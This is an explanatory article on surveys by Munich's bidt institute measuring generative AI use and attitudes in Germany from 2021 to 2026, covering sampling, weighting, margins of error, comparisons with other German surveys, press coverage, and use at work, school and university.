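# Surveys by the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) on generative AI use and attitudes in Germany

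## The institute, its surveys and how they were carried out

The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt, from its German name, Bayerisches Forschungsinstitut für Digitale Transformation) in Munich studies how digital technology changes society, the economy and government. It belongs to the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities. Since 2023 it has surveyed people in Germany about generative AI, meaning AI systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, program code, video or music. The surveys cover who has used such systems, at work or elsewhere, what people fear from them, and whether the state should regulate them more strictly.

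bidt is a small institute, with 36 staff at the end of 2025 and 35 research projects, some its own and some at other Bavarian universities, according to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026). In its early years it did not spend its full budget and made little effort to win outside grants. Now that it does spend the full budget, it has begun to apply for grants and has won money from the federal research ministry and the European Union. It works closely with the Bavarian science ministry. Two of its directors advise the ministry on AI, and the minister, Markus Blume, gave the opening speech at the October 2025 conference where bidt presented its latest large survey. This relationship is relevant because the survey reports end with advice to government.

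The surveys come from the institute's Think Tank, a department headed by Roland Stürz. Its staff write the reports, which, according to the series imprint, give the authors' views and not those of the institute as a whole. Percentages can therefore fairly be attributed to bidt, but a recommendation on AI law is the view of the few people who signed it.

### The surveys

bidt does not do the interviewing itself. It pays a market research firm to find respondents and collect their answers, and the firm has changed often. The series begins before ChatGPT, with bidt and SZ-Institut's *Das bidt-SZ-Digitalbarometer*, a joint project with the institute of the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. The polling firm forsa questioned 9,044 people for it in August and September 2021 about internet use, digital skills, online government services and AI in general.

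*Prevalence and acceptance of generative AI in Germany and in German workplaces* (Schlude, Schwind and colleagues) reports bidt's first survey specifically on generative AI, from the summer of 2023. *Prevalence of generative AI in private and professional life 2024* (Schlude, Harles and colleagues) reports a follow-up survey with a sample half the size. In 2025 bidt repeated its large 2021 survey and included generative AI use for the first time. *Ergebnisbericht zum bidt-Digitalbarometer 2025* (Schlude, Harles and colleagues, 2025) describes that survey's design in a long appendix.

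| Survey | Fieldwork | Firm | Respondents | Minimum age | Mode | Population represented | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 Digitalbarometer | 9 Aug to 13 Sept 2021 | forsa | 9,044 | 14 | 7,644 online, 1,400 by telephone | Residents of Germany | 4,146 in work |
| 2023 survey | 20 July to 4 Aug 2023 | DCORE | 3,020 | 16 | Online | Internet users | 1,008 in full-time work, 981 students |
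| 2024 survey | 30 Sept to 15 Oct 2024 | Reppublika Research & Analytics | 1,500 | 18 | Online | Internet users | 768 in work |
| 2025 Digitalbarometer | 22 Jan to 6 Mar 2025 | forsa | 9,031 | 14 | 7,631 online, 1,400 by telephone | Residents of Germany | 3,976 employees, 634 people aged 14 to 29 |
| 2026 international survey, German part | 28 Jan to 2 Mar 2026 | Ipsos | 1,000 | 18 | Online | Internet users | 621 in work |

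Between 2022 and 2023 bidt also ran the Digitalbarometer in six other European countries, but not in Germany.

The 2026 survey needs some explanation, since it is newer than the 2025 Digitalbarometer and deals partly with AI. In its annual report bidt announced questions on AI in the military, in policing, in university study and at work, along with digital skills and the importance of technology in society. Ipsos put them to 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries, according to bidt's *Homeoffice Anfang 2026* (2026), a study of working from home that used part of the data. Two publications on AI had come out of it by June 2026. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) deals with support for military AI, and Jungherr (2026), in *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*, adds policing. (Both date the fieldwork simply to January, though it ran into March.)

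Neither publication measures how many people use generative AI. The latest bidt figures on general use are still from the answers that forsa collected between January and March 2025. The institute's publication list contained no newer population survey on that question in August 2026, and bidt had not announced one in the press releases on its site in October 2026. The list did include a study of OneTutor, an AI tutor for university courses, but its respondents were lecturers and students.

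### Weighting

Survey samples don't match the population exactly, because some groups answer more readily than others and clients sometimes order extra respondents from one group. Weighting corrects for this by counting some answers more than others, so that the sample matches the population on a few known characteristics. For 2023 and 2024, these were age, gender, education and federal state, with targets from b4p ("best for planning"), a German study of media use and consumption. In 2023, Schlude and colleagues also calculated a separate set of weights for people in full-time work.

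For the 2025 survey, forsa weighted the answers differently, using the combination of gender and age, the distribution across the federal states, and how often people use the internet. It used a method called raking, in which it first adjusts the weights so that gender and age fit the official statistics, then adjusts them for the states. The second adjustment slightly upsets the fit for gender and age, so forsa repeats the process until all the totals fit about as well as they can.

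Schlude and colleagues do not name education among the characteristics for 2025. Of the 9,031 respondents, 1,233 had no school certificate or only the lowest one, while 3,989 had a university entrance qualification or its vocational counterpart. People with more schooling use generative AI more, so if the highly educated were over-represented and the weights did not correct for it, the reported share of users would be somewhat too high. Readers cannot tell from the published tables whether this happened or how large the effect was.

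The 2025 weights had to correct large imbalances in the sample. forsa interviewed about 900 people in each of eight federal states, including North Rhine-Westphalia and Saxony, although North Rhine-Westphalia has more than four times as many inhabitants as Saxony. Samples of equal size help with comparisons between states, which the report makes for digital skills, but in national figures a respondent from North Rhine-Westphalia has to count several times as much as one from Saxony. People under 30 were also underrepresented. They made up only 7 percent of the sample (634 respondents) but roughly a fifth of the population aged 14 and over, so each of them has to count as nearly three people.

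### The margin of error

Even a perfectly random sample would miss the true figure by a little, simply because of who happened to be in it. The margin of error describes how much. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the usual formula at 95 percent confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a random sample's result and the true value. The multiplier is 1.96 because about 95 percent of random samples give results within 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

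A result of 73 percent among the 252 adult pupils in the 2023 survey has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 252) ≈ 0.055). The true share could plausibly lie between 67.5 and 78.5 percent, so a gap of four points between these pupils and some other group would be little evidence of a real difference.

The margin of error for a percentage depends on the size of the group it describes. For the whole 2025 sample, the formula gives a margin of about one percentage point at most, but for the 634 respondents under 30 it gives nearly four. Halving the margin requires four times as many respondents.

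The 2023 survey had 3,020 respondents, including 981 students, nearly a third of the sample, and 1,008 people in full-time work. bidt seems to have aimed for about 1,000 in each group so that it could report on them separately, and it did publish one report on workplaces and another on schools and universities. The design suits those reports. For figures about all internet users, however, the students' answers have to be weighted down to roughly their real share, which makes the results less precise than a sample of 3,020 would normally provide.

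How much precision this costs depends on that real share. Suppose students make up 5 percent of internet users. Each student's answer then counts for about 0.15 of a person and everybody else's for about 1.4. Statisticians estimate the loss with an effective sample size:

effective *n* = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With these numbers, the survey is about as precise for the general population as a simple random sample of 2,250 people, and the margin of error around a share of 36 percent grows from 1.7 to 2.0 percentage points. The other weights for age, education and region would widen the margin further.

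The characteristics that Schlude and colleagues list for the 2023 weights do not include being a student, which may be a more serious problem. Weighting by age and education reduces the share of young, well-educated people to the right level but does not change the proportion of students among them. If most of the young, well-educated respondents were students, they would still represent people of the same age and education who already have jobs. bidt reports that hardly any group uses tools like ChatGPT more than students do, so this could have slightly raised the 2023 share of users and made the trend to 2024 look flatter than it was.

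### How the firms found their respondents

This arithmetic assumes random selection, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of being asked. It is unclear whether the bidt surveys meet that condition. For the 2025 Digitalbarometer, Schlude and colleagues state that forsa drew the sample, collected the data and weighted them. Their appendix describes the weighting and the skills test in detail but does not explain how forsa recruited people, online or by telephone. The reports on the 2023 and 2024 surveys, which name DCORE and Reppublika as the firms involved, do not explain recruitment either.

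This gap matters because a firm can build an online panel either by telephoning people at random and inviting them to join or by letting anyone sign up through a website. People who volunteer for online surveys are probably more comfortable with computers than the average internet user, which can bias the results of a question about ChatGPT. Weighting by age and education does not remove this difference.

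Reppublika may well have used quotas and weighting in 2024, though this is a guess. The best evidence comes from bidt's 2026 study of working from home, for which bidt reports that Reppublika used quotas for gender, age, education and region and then weighted the results on the same characteristics. Ipsos also used quotas in the 2026 international survey. With quotas, a firm accepts respondents until it has enough from each group, such as women over 50. The sample should then match the population on those characteristics, but nobody knows what chance any given person had of being included. The margins of error above are therefore best treated as a minimum, because they cover random sampling error but not systematic bias in who takes part.

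### People who are rarely or never online

An online survey cannot reach people who do not use the internet, and it rarely reaches those who hardly use it. In 2021 bidt and SZ-Institut found that 9 percent of people aged 14 and over did not use the internet privately. Nearly half of these non-users said that none of the suggested changes, such as cheaper devices, simpler websites or someone to help, would get them online.

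To include such people, forsa added 1,400 telephone interviews with non-users and light users of the internet, in 2021 and again in 2025. In 2025 this group was on average 76 years old, compared with 55 for the online respondents. None were under 30, and only eleven were under 50. About a third lived in households with less than 2,000 euros a month after tax, compared with roughly an eighth of the online sample. Of the 984 respondents aged 80 or over, 609 took part by telephone, so an online survey alone would mostly reach people who are not typical of that age group.

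Surveying a different population can change the reported share of generative AI users even if behaviour stays the same. If 36 percent of internet users have tried generative AI, and 9 percent of the population is offline and has not, the share among all residents is about 33 percent. Whole-population figures from the 2025 Digitalbarometer cover a wider group than those from 2023 or 2024.

Some 2025 results still exclude the telephone group. Schlude and colleagues showed their eleven statements on AI skills only to online respondents, because they expected people who seldom go online to find the statements too hard and break off the interview. They had chosen the eleven from 60 they tested on 1,500 internet users in September and October 2024, evidently in the 2024 survey. The skills scores are self-assessments and apply only to internet users.

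### Errors and corrections in the published record

bidt has revised the online report on its 2023 survey since first publishing it. A note at the end lists changes to the text and to a chart's labels on 15 March and 21 June 2024, concerning how answers were assigned to categories and the context of use. Asterisks link the note to passages on what people use text tools for privately and on how many employees use them only for work or elsewhere as well. If these figures are quoted from a press article of late 2023 or early 2024, they are worth checking against the current version.

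In their 2024 report, Schlude and colleagues mistakenly date the previous year's survey to September and October 2023. According to the 2023 report, DCORE finished that survey on 4 August 2023. The 2024 survey took place in autumn, so the two were about fourteen months apart, not twelve.

A similar mix-up affects the reported sample size of the 2025 Digitalbarometer. bidt's annual report gives 9,044 respondents, 7,644 of them online, but those are the 2021 figures. The detailed report gives 9,031 respondents, 7,631 of them online, and its breakdowns by gender, age and state add up to that total. A correction to the detailed report on 24 October 2025 replaced unweighted averages with weighted ones in the tables on digital and AI skills.

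## How many people use generative AI, and how the results were reported

bidt's best-known figures count ever-use, which means that a respondent has used generative AI at least once. A single question to ChatGPT a year before the interview is enough. bidt also measured awareness, the share of people who have heard of the technology, and in 2024 weekly use, the share of users who had turned to it at least once a week over the previous four weeks.

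| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey | 2025 Digitalbarometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Internet users aged 16 and over | Internet users aged 18 and over | All residents aged 14 and over |
| Had heard of generative AI | 81% | 73% | Not reported |
| Ever-use | 36% | 35% | 44% |
| Weekly use, among users | Not reported | 43% | Not reported |
| Weekly use, among the whole base | Not reported | About 15% (43% of 35%) | Not reported |

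About one in seven internet users used generative AI in a typical week in autumn 2024. About 17 percent of generative AI users, or 6 percent of all internet users, used it almost daily.

In 2025, bidt asked residents whether they had heard of AI in general, and 99 percent had. There is therefore no 2025 figure comparable to the awareness figures from 2023 and 2024. When calculating how many people had ever used generative AI, Schlude and colleagues excluded the 81 people who answered "don't know" and counted everyone who was offline as a non-user.

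### Who uses it, for what, and with which tools

Age makes the largest difference. In early 2025, 85 percent of people under 30 had used generative AI. The share was 62 percent at ages 30 to 49, 30 percent at 50 to 64, 12 percent at 65 to 79, and 4 percent at 80 or over. The share among pupils, students, trainees and others in training was 88 percent, according to bidt (2025).

Use also rose with schooling. Among people with no school certificate or only the lowest one, 16 percent had used generative AI, compared with 31 percent of those with an intermediate certificate and 59 percent of those with a university entrance qualification or its vocational counterpart. Part of this gap reflects age, because older Germans more often left school with the lowest certificate. The published chart shows age and schooling separately, so readers cannot tell how large that part is. In the 2024 survey,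 which covered only internet users, the gap was narrower, at 25 percent against 50 percent.

The only figures on private use are from 2023 and cover people who had used generative AI for text or program code. Of these, 56 percent had looked up information with it, 48 percent had summarised texts, 42 percent had written new texts, and 42 percent had held conversations. Another use, translating program code between programming languages, was reported by 27 percent. Users of text and code tools made up 32 percent of internet users, so this would mean that nearly 9 percent of all internet users had translated code this way by the summer of 2023, which seems far too high. Some respondents may have had ordinary translation in mind or ticked the boxes carelessly. bidt corrected this passage, among others, in 2024.

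In autumn 2024, 81 percent of users had tried ChatGPT, far more than had tried Google's Gemini (30 percent) or Microsoft's Copilot (26 percent). ChatGPT's lead has since shrunk considerably. Neiss's *TÜV-KI-Studie 2026* (2026), an article on a trade site for data storage, reports a 2026 survey for the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, in which 76 percent of users had used ChatGPT and 60 percent Gemini. The share who had used Anthropic's Claude had risen from 3 to 22 percent within a year.

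### Did use stagnate between 2023 and 2024?

In their 2024 report, Schlude and colleagues concluded that use was about the same as the year before. The check below is based on the published percentages, but bidt has not published the result.

For a difference between two independent samples, the margin of error combines the uncertainty of both:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 3,020 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,500) ≈ 0.03

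The fall from 36 to 35 percent therefore has a margin of error of three points, so the share of people who had ever used generative AI could have fallen by as much as four points or risen by as much as two. Weighting widens the margin further, to about three and a half points if it reduced precision as much in 2024 as the extra student interviews did in 2023.

The higher minimum age alone could account for the missing percentage point. People aged 16 and 17 make up about 2 percent of internet users aged 16 and over. If 70 percent of them had used generative AI in 2023, leaving them out would have lowered that year's figure from 36 to about 35 percent.

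The results so far are consistent with stagnation, but ever-use is an odd measure of it. Someone who has tried ChatGPT once counts as a user forever, so the figure can hardly fall unless people forget they used it or the makeup of the population changes. A flat figure means that almost nobody tried the technology for the first time in fourteen months. It doesn't show whether existing users had lost interest, which is what people usually mean when they say a hype is over.

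However, bidt's own figures suggest that regular use grew. In 2023, 17 percent of internet users had used generative AI for text or code exactly once, and only 15 percent had done so several times. In 2024, about 15 percent used generative AI every week. Weekly use could have stayed level only if nearly all repeat users in 2023 were already using it weekly. The comparison is not exact because the 2024 figure also includes image and video tools, but these can explain only part of the difference. Including them in 2023 raised the share who had ever used generative AI from 32 to 36 percent. Schlude and colleagues did mention that the share of repeat users had risen slightly.

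Reported awareness of generative AI fell from 81 to 73 percent, and the margin of error for that difference is under three points. Millions of people are unlikely to have forgotten about it while it was constantly in the news, so something about the measurement must have changed.

The difference may be due to wording. In 2023, Schlude and colleagues told respondents what the technology was for, namely creating or checking texts and program code, or creating images and videos. The text of the 2024 report uses only the general term "generative AI", which may be unfamiliar even to someone who knows that a computer can write a letter. Another possible explanation is the change of polling firm from DCORE to Reppublika, which may have reached people with less interest in technology.

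Either change could have lowered ever-use along with awareness. Among those who had heard of generative AI, the share of users rose from 44 percent (36 out of 81) to 48 percent (35 out of 73). If awareness had stayed at 81 percent and 48 percent of that group had been users, ever-use in 2024 would have been 39 percent. This is close to an upper limit, because people who don't recognise the term are less likely to be users. Any true figure between 35 and 39 percent would fit the evidence, and the upper part of that range would be modest growth from 36 percent.

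### The jump to 44 percent

About four months after the 2024 survey, forsa's interviews produced a figure nine points higher. This difference has a margin of error of under three points before weighting and probably around four after, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The two surveys also covered different populations, but the differences largely cancel out. People aged 14 to 17 are about 4 percent of residents aged 14 and over. If 90 percent of them had used generative AI, excluding them would lower the 2025 figure from 44 to 42 percent. Excluding people who are offline would raise it again. If 5 to 9 percent of residents are offline, the 2025 figure for adult internet users would be 44 to 46 percent, at least nine points above the 2024 figure of 35 percent.

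Most of the increase came from young people. In 2024, 64 percent of internet users aged 18 to 29 had used generative AI. In the 2025 survey, a few months later, 85 percent of residents aged 14 to 29 had. Even if all the 14- to 17-year-olds had used it, the figure for 18- to 29-year-olds would still have been about 81 percent. Use did not visibly increase among people aged 65 and over.

This pattern could have come from real growth among young adults or from an unrepresentative sample of them. If the few respondents under 30 were unusually well educated or keen on technology, their heavy weights would have magnified the error.

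The usage rates also suggest that the weights, which apparently ignored schooling, left highly educated people overrepresented in the sample. If the rates are 16, 31 and 59 percent for the lowest, intermediate and highest levels of schooling, and 44 percent overall, people with the highest level must make up about 46 percent of the weighted sample even if nobody had the lowest level, and more than half if one person in ten did. Their share of the German population is well below half. With a more realistic mix of 28 percent low, 32 percent intermediate and 40 percent high, the same rates would average 38 percent. The proper correction would be smaller than this six-point difference, because schooling is related to age and forsa did weight by age, but it could still be several points.

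Growth in use probably explains some of the rest. In the TÜV-Verband's surveys, the share of people who had ever used generative AI rose by 12 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, or about a point a month. At that rate, use would have grown by roughly four points between the two bidt surveys. Without the 2024 survey, the bidt series would show an unremarkable rise from 36 percent in mid-2023 to 44 percent a year and a half later. Most likely, use grew moderately throughout, the 2024 figure was somewhat too low, and the 2025 figure was somewhat too high. How much each contributed is unknown. bidt could narrow this down by publishing the exact questions and reweighting the 2025 data by education.

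### Other German surveys

Several other organisations have asked similar questions, and their results for 2026 range from 42 to 81 percent.

The highest figure comes from the TÜV-Verband, for which forsa asks people aged 16 and over whether they have ever tried or used generative AI. The 2023 survey covered only ChatGPT, according to Aussiedlerbote's *One year of ChatGPT*, and found that 37 percent had tried or used it, 14 points more than in April of that year. The 2024 survey of 1,001 people took place in October, according to heise online's *AI in the workplace*, so it ran at about the same time as bidt's.

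Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, has changed its question several times. A year after ChatGPT's launch, it found in a telephone survey of 1,004 people that one in three had tried an AI chatbot. In 2024 it put the use of generative AI in general at 40 percent. Bitkom (2026) reports the share of people in a March and April 2025 survey who used applications such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini at least now and then. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) counts people who use AI at work or privately.

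The Federal Statistical Office (Statistisches Bundesamt) has the strictest definition. *42 % der 16- bis 74-Jährigen in Deutschland nutzen 2026 generative KI-Tools*, released on 2 December 2026, defines a user as someone who created new content such as text, images, code or video with generative AI in the three months before the interview.

| Source | Year of survey | Population | What counts as use | Share |
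|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlude and colleagues | 2023 | Internet users, 16+ | Used at least once | 36% |
| Aussiedlerbote, on the TÜV-Verband | 2023 | 16+ | Has used ChatGPT | 37% |
| Bitkom | 2023 | 16+ | Has tried an AI chatbot | One in three |
| Schlude and colleagues | 2024 | Internet users, 18+ | Used at least once | 35% |
| Bitkom | 2024 | "Germans" | Uses generative AI | 40% |
| Neiss, on the TÜV-Verband | 2024 | 16+ | Has tried or used it | 53% |
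| Schlude and colleagues | 2025 | Residents, 14+ | Used at least once | 44% |
| Bitkom | 2025 | 16+ | Uses such tools at least now and then | 67% |
| Neiss, on the TÜV-Verband | 2025 | 16+ | Has tried or used it | 65% |
| Statistisches Bundesamt | 2025 | 16 to 74 | Created content in the last three months | 32% |
| Bitkom | 2026 | 16+ | Uses AI at work or privately | 58% |
| Neiss, on the TÜV-Verband | 2026 | 16+ | Has tried or used it | 81% |
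| Statistisches Bundesamt | 2026 | 16 to 74 | Created content in the last three months | 42% |

The TÜV-Verband's 81 percent and the statistical office's 42 percent can both be right because the two surveys count users differently. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a recipe last winter and never used it again counts as a user for the TÜV-Verband but not for the statistical office. Someone who asks it questions every week might not count for the statistical office either, if she does not consider the answers new content that she has created.

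The other 2026 results fall between or below the figures for these two definitions. In the TÜV-Verband survey, 32 percent of users, or about 26 percent of all respondents, use AI daily. Bitkom found that 34 percent of people use AI at least weekly. The figures rise to 42 percent for people who recently created content with it, 58 percent for those who describe themselves as users and 81 percent for those who have ever tried it. Stricter definitions give lower figures, as one would expect if the surveys were measuring much the same behaviour.

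Different definitions may not be the only reason the survey results differ. The TÜV-Verband's 2026 survey, which forsa conducted online, could not reach people without internet access, so its figure of 61 percent for people aged 65 and over may well be too high.

Estimates of generative AI use differ so much between surveys that a single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the question asked. In October 2024, bidt found 35 percent and the TÜV-Verband found 53 percent. Bitkom found 67 percent in March and April 2025, compared with 44 percent in bidt's survey, for which forsa had just finished the interviews. Mentioning familiar products in the question may have reminded people of tools they wouldn't otherwise have thought of as generative AI.

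Between 2023 and 2024, when bidt found no growth, Bitkom and the TÜV-Verband both reported higher figures. Each had broadened its question from chatbots, or from ChatGPT alone, to generative AI as a whole, so some of the increase comes from the change in wording. bidt's 36 percent already included image and video tools, which added four points to the figure for text and code. Subtracting a similar amount from the other two surveys' increases would leave little of Bitkom's rise, but most of the TÜV-Verband's 16 points. Bitkom's later drop from 67 to 58 percent is also much better explained by a change of wording than by a loss of users, since the TÜV-Verband and the statistical office recorded increases of 16 and 10 points that year.

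### How the press reported the figures

The bidt press release, *The hype surrounding generative AI is levelling off*, made a stronger claim of stagnation than the study did. A subheading said that use in Germany was "stagnating", and the release described the 35 percent who had ever tried generative AI as "only 35 percent" who "use this technology so far". This wording overstates how many people were regular users and makes a cumulative figure look like evidence of fading interest.

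The release lacked some information that would have softened its message. bidt did not mention that repeat use had risen slightly or that 43 percent of all users were active every week, though it did give the corresponding figure for employees. It reported that 73 percent of internet users had heard of generative AI, but not that the figure had been 81 percent the year before. The earlier figure is also missing from the text of the study, although the drop is the clearest sign that the two surveys may not be comparable.

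Trade media repeated the story with little change. For example, *Hype around generative AI has subsided, according to study*, on the website of the industrial valve trade fair Valve World Expo, repeated the press release nearly word for word, including the sentence about the 35 percent figure.

heise online, a large German technology news site, wrote its own article and concentrated on work. It introduced some new errors. The headline of heise online's *A quarter of Germans use generative AI at work* refers to all Germans, but the figure is for people in employment, as the first sentence of the article correctly has it. heise online also reported that more than half of users at work did so weekly, where bidt had 46 percent, and that use at work had increased slightly, where bidt saw no significant change. And it turned the 44 percent of professional users who knew of guidelines at their workplace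 into 44 percent of companies. These mistakes are in the English version, which heise online translated with technical assistance, and some may have arisen there.

bidt gave the higher 2025 figure much less attention. Its October 2025 release led with digital skills and gave the 88 percent for people in training, but not the 44 percent for the population. In the accompanying report, Schlude and colleagues described generative AI as already widespread, but did not compare the result with the previous autumn's 35 percent or return to the question of stagnation. Leaving out a direct comparison was defensible because the surveys differed in design, but readers who had seen the 2024 headlines were not told that the reported share had risen.

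Reports on generative AI, including bidt's, often present the share of people who have ever used it as the share who use it now. In November 2026, Rhein-Zeitung's *Studien zur KI-Nutzung* (2026) reported that four in five people in Germany "use" generative AI, which matches the TÜV-Verband's figure for people who have ever tried it.

Hardly anyone seems to have disputed bidt's usage figures in print, but documented cases of politicians or outside researchers relying on them are also hard to find.

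## Use at work, at school and at university

bidt found professional use almost unchanged between its first two surveys and much higher in the third. In summer 2023, 26 percent of internet-using employees had used generative AI for their job, a figure that covers only tools for text and program code. In autumn 2024, 25 percent of people in work had used generative AI of any kind professionally. By early 2025 the share was 37 percent.

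| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey | 2025 Digitalbarometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base for professional use | Internet-using employees (1,008 in full-time work) | Internet users in work (768) | People in work (4,196) |
| Professional use | 26% (text and code only) | 25% | 37% |
| More than once | Not reported | Not reported | 27% |
| Checked the results, among professional users | 67% | 70% | Not reported |
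| Workplace has guidelines, among those who had heard of generative AI | 21% | About a fifth | Not reported |
| Employer provides its own system | Not reported | 18% of those who had heard of generative AI | 22% of all people in work |

The difference between 2023 and 2024 is well within the margin of error. For the rise from 25 to 37 percent, the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 768 + 0.37 × 0.63 / 4,196) ≈ 0.017

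The rise of 12 points is about seven standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if weighting halved the effective size of both samples, it would still be nearly five.

Differences between the surveys could explain part of the rise in professional use. The share of people in work who had heard of the term "generative AI" grew only from 79 percent in 2024 to 84 percent in 2025, and professional use among them rose from 32 to 44 percent, so familiarity with the term probably isn't the reason. Education is a more likely explanation, because the 2025 sample probably included too many highly educated people, as the figures for ever-use suggested. Professional use was 14 percent among people with the lowest level of schooling, 23 percent at the intermediate level and 48 percent at the highest. If these groups actually made up 20, 35 and 45 percent of people in work, overall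 professional use would be 32 percent. Professional use therefore very likely grew, but perhaps by 7 points rather than 12.

In 2024, most people who used generative AI at work did so only occasionally. Schlude and colleagues found that 46 percent of professional users had used it at least weekly in the previous four weeks, which is about one in nine people in work. Bidt's *Ein KI-Tutor geht in die Lehre* (2026), a study of an AI tutor that also cites the 2025 data, reports that 56 percent of people in work had used generative AI for some purpose, but roughly a third of them had never used it professionally.

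Professional use in 2025 varied widely by sector. It was highest in business, scientific and technical services, including real estate, at 55 percent, followed by education and personal services at 50 percent and finance and insurance at 45 percent. It was 26 percent in construction and in health and social care, and 24 percent in retail and wholesale. Some sectors had as few as 175 respondents, giving a margin of error of about seven points, so the gap between the top and bottom sectors is clear, but the order of neighbouring sectors is uncertain.

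Use of generative AI was nearly the same, at 34 to 38 percent, in firms of every size up to 4,999 employees, and reached 45 percent in larger firms. Schlude and colleagues write that use was much more common in large firms than in small ones, but their figures show this only for the largest firms.

### What professional users report

In 2023 people used text and code tools at work mainly to summarise texts (45 percent of professional users), write new ones (42 percent) and look up information (38 percent). A quarter said they had created program code. That would mean more than 6 percent of all internet-using employees had done so by the summer of 2023, which seems too high, as does the corresponding figure for private use.

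Most professional users were satisfied with generative AI. In 2023, 64 percent agreed that it had saved them working time, and 60 percent that they could make good use of the results. In 2024, over 60 percent agreed with each of these statements, and over 60 percent also said it had helped them with difficult tasks. Only about one in ten disagreed. The 2024 sample contained only about 190 professional users, so the margin of error is roughly seven percentage points and small changes between the years could be due to chance.

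In 2023, 67 percent said they had checked AI results for accuracy, and in 2024, 70 percent said they had reviewed them critically. The 2023 figure was higher, at 77 percent, among people who knew that generative AI can produce false statements. Neither question measured how often people checked or whether they found the errors, and respondents like to say that they check carefully.

Hidden use at work seems to have been the exception in 2023. Schlude and colleagues found that 79 percent of professional users said their employer or supervisor knew about their use, while 18 percent said their employer or supervisor did not know.

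These answers do not measure productivity. The respondents had chosen to use the tool, in many cases presumably because it suited their work, so their experience is weak evidence about colleagues who saw no use for it. If 60 percent of professional users saved time in 2024, they made up only about 15 percent of everyone in work. bidt did not report how much time they saved, or whether they had subtracted the time spent writing instructions and correcting mistakes. Respondents could also only guess how long the same task would have taken without the tool.

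An experiment avoids these problems by giving the tool to randomly chosen workers and comparing their output with that of the others. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), in *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI*, cite early case studies and field experiments that found productivity gains in call centres, text-based office work and software development. The satisfaction that bidt's respondents report is consistent with those results, but the surveys don't estimate the effect on productivity.

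### Workplace rules and company systems

Among employees who had heard of generative AI, 21 percent reported guidelines for it at their workplace in 2023, and about a fifth did in 2024. The share who said there were none fell from two thirds to 53 percent, mainly because more people said they didn't know. In 2023, almost half of those without guidelines wanted some, and a quarter did not.

In 2024, 44 percent of employees who used generative AI for work said their firm had guidelines on it, compared with 14 percent of those who had heard of it but not used it for work. Clear rules may encourage people to try the technology, but it is just as possible that users are more likely to notice the rules, or that firms write them once staff have started using it.

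Systems that firms had developed or adapted for their own use became more common. The published figures, 18 percent in 2024 and 22 percent in 2025, understate the increase because the 2024 figure excludes employees who had never heard of generative AI. If none of these employees had such a system, the 2024 share among all people in work was about 14 percent (18 percent of 79 percent), and the increase was eight points. In firms with at least 5,000 employees, 45 percent of people reported such a system, compared with 13 percent in firms with 20 to 249 employees. Large firms can spread the cost over many users, and employees of small firms can use ChatGPT instead.

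### Why surveys of firms give lower figures

The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), part of the Federal Employment Agency, surveys employers instead of workers. Its Establishment Panel covers around 15,000 establishments a year. An establishment is a single place of work, such as a factory or branch office, with at least one employee who pays social insurance contributions. Between July and November 2025, 24 percent of establishments reported using generative AI, and another 9 percent planned to.

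This figure is lower than bidt's 37 percent partly because it counts all establishments equally, regardless of size. Among establishments with 200 or more employees, 48 percent use generative AI, compared with 21 percent of those with fewer than ten. As a result, the 24 percent of establishments that use it employ nearly 40 percent of the workforce covered by social insurance.

This result doesn't necessarily agree with bidt's, because not everyone in those establishments uses the technology. If nobody elsewhere used it, nine in ten people there would have to use it for 37 percent of all workers to be users. Friedrich and Kagerl point out that a firm's administration may write texts with it while hardly anyone in production or logistics does. They also cite an estimate by Bick and colleagues that 31 percent of workers in Germany used AI at work in 2025.

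Much of the remaining gap probably comes from use that employers do not know about or do not regard as the establishment's own. Suppose that each worker has a 34 percent chance of having used generative AI professionally, as in bidt's smallest firms, and that colleagues' chances are independent. The probability that an establishment with five workers has at least one user is then

1 − (1 − 0.34)⁵ ≈ 0.87

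The true probability is lower because colleagues do similar work and influence each other, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 87 percent and the 21 percent that small establishments report. Friedrich and Kagerl therefore treat their figure as a lower bound for use at work. bidt's figure also includes people who tried a tool once, as well as self-employed people without staff, whom the IAB does not cover.

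The gap was even wider in 2023. Only 5 percent of establishments in the IAB survey dated their use back to that year, although bidt had found that 26 percent of internet-using employees used text and code tools, most of them reportedly with their employer's knowledge. The IAB asked about 2023 in retrospect, so managers may have misremembered, or given the year the firm bought licences rather than the year a supervisor first saw somebody using ChatGPT. The rapid growth in the IAB figures, from 5 to 24 percent in two years, may therefore partly reflect employers officially adopting tools their staff already used.

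The two sources also measure rules differently. The IAB found that 21 percent of the establishments using generative AI had rules for it and another 22 percent planned them. bidt's figure for 2023 is also 21 percent, but this is a coincidence, since it is a share of employees, including those in workplaces that did not use the technology.

### Pupils and students in 2023

bidt's only detailed figures on education come from the 2023 survey. For Schlude, Mendel and colleagues, in *Prevalence and acceptance of generative AI at schools and universities*, DCORE questioned 252 pupils and 981 students, all aged 18 or over. Some of the students were working people who studied part-time.

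| | Adult pupils | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Had used generative AI for text or images | 73% | 78% |
| Had used it for text or code several times | 39% | 38% |
| Saved time, among users for school or study | 59% | 62% |
| Teachers unaware of their use, among the same users | 31% | 35% |
| No rules, among those who had heard of generative AI | Over half | 41% |
| Want more supervised exams | 38% | 47% |
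| In favour of a general ban in education | 28% | 31% |
| Against such a ban | 42% | 37% |

Pupils and students were about twice as likely as internet users in general to have ever used generative AI. The five-point gap between pupils and students is within the margin of error of about six points. The gender difference was clearer: 43 percent of male learners had used text tools several times, compared with 33 percent of female learners.

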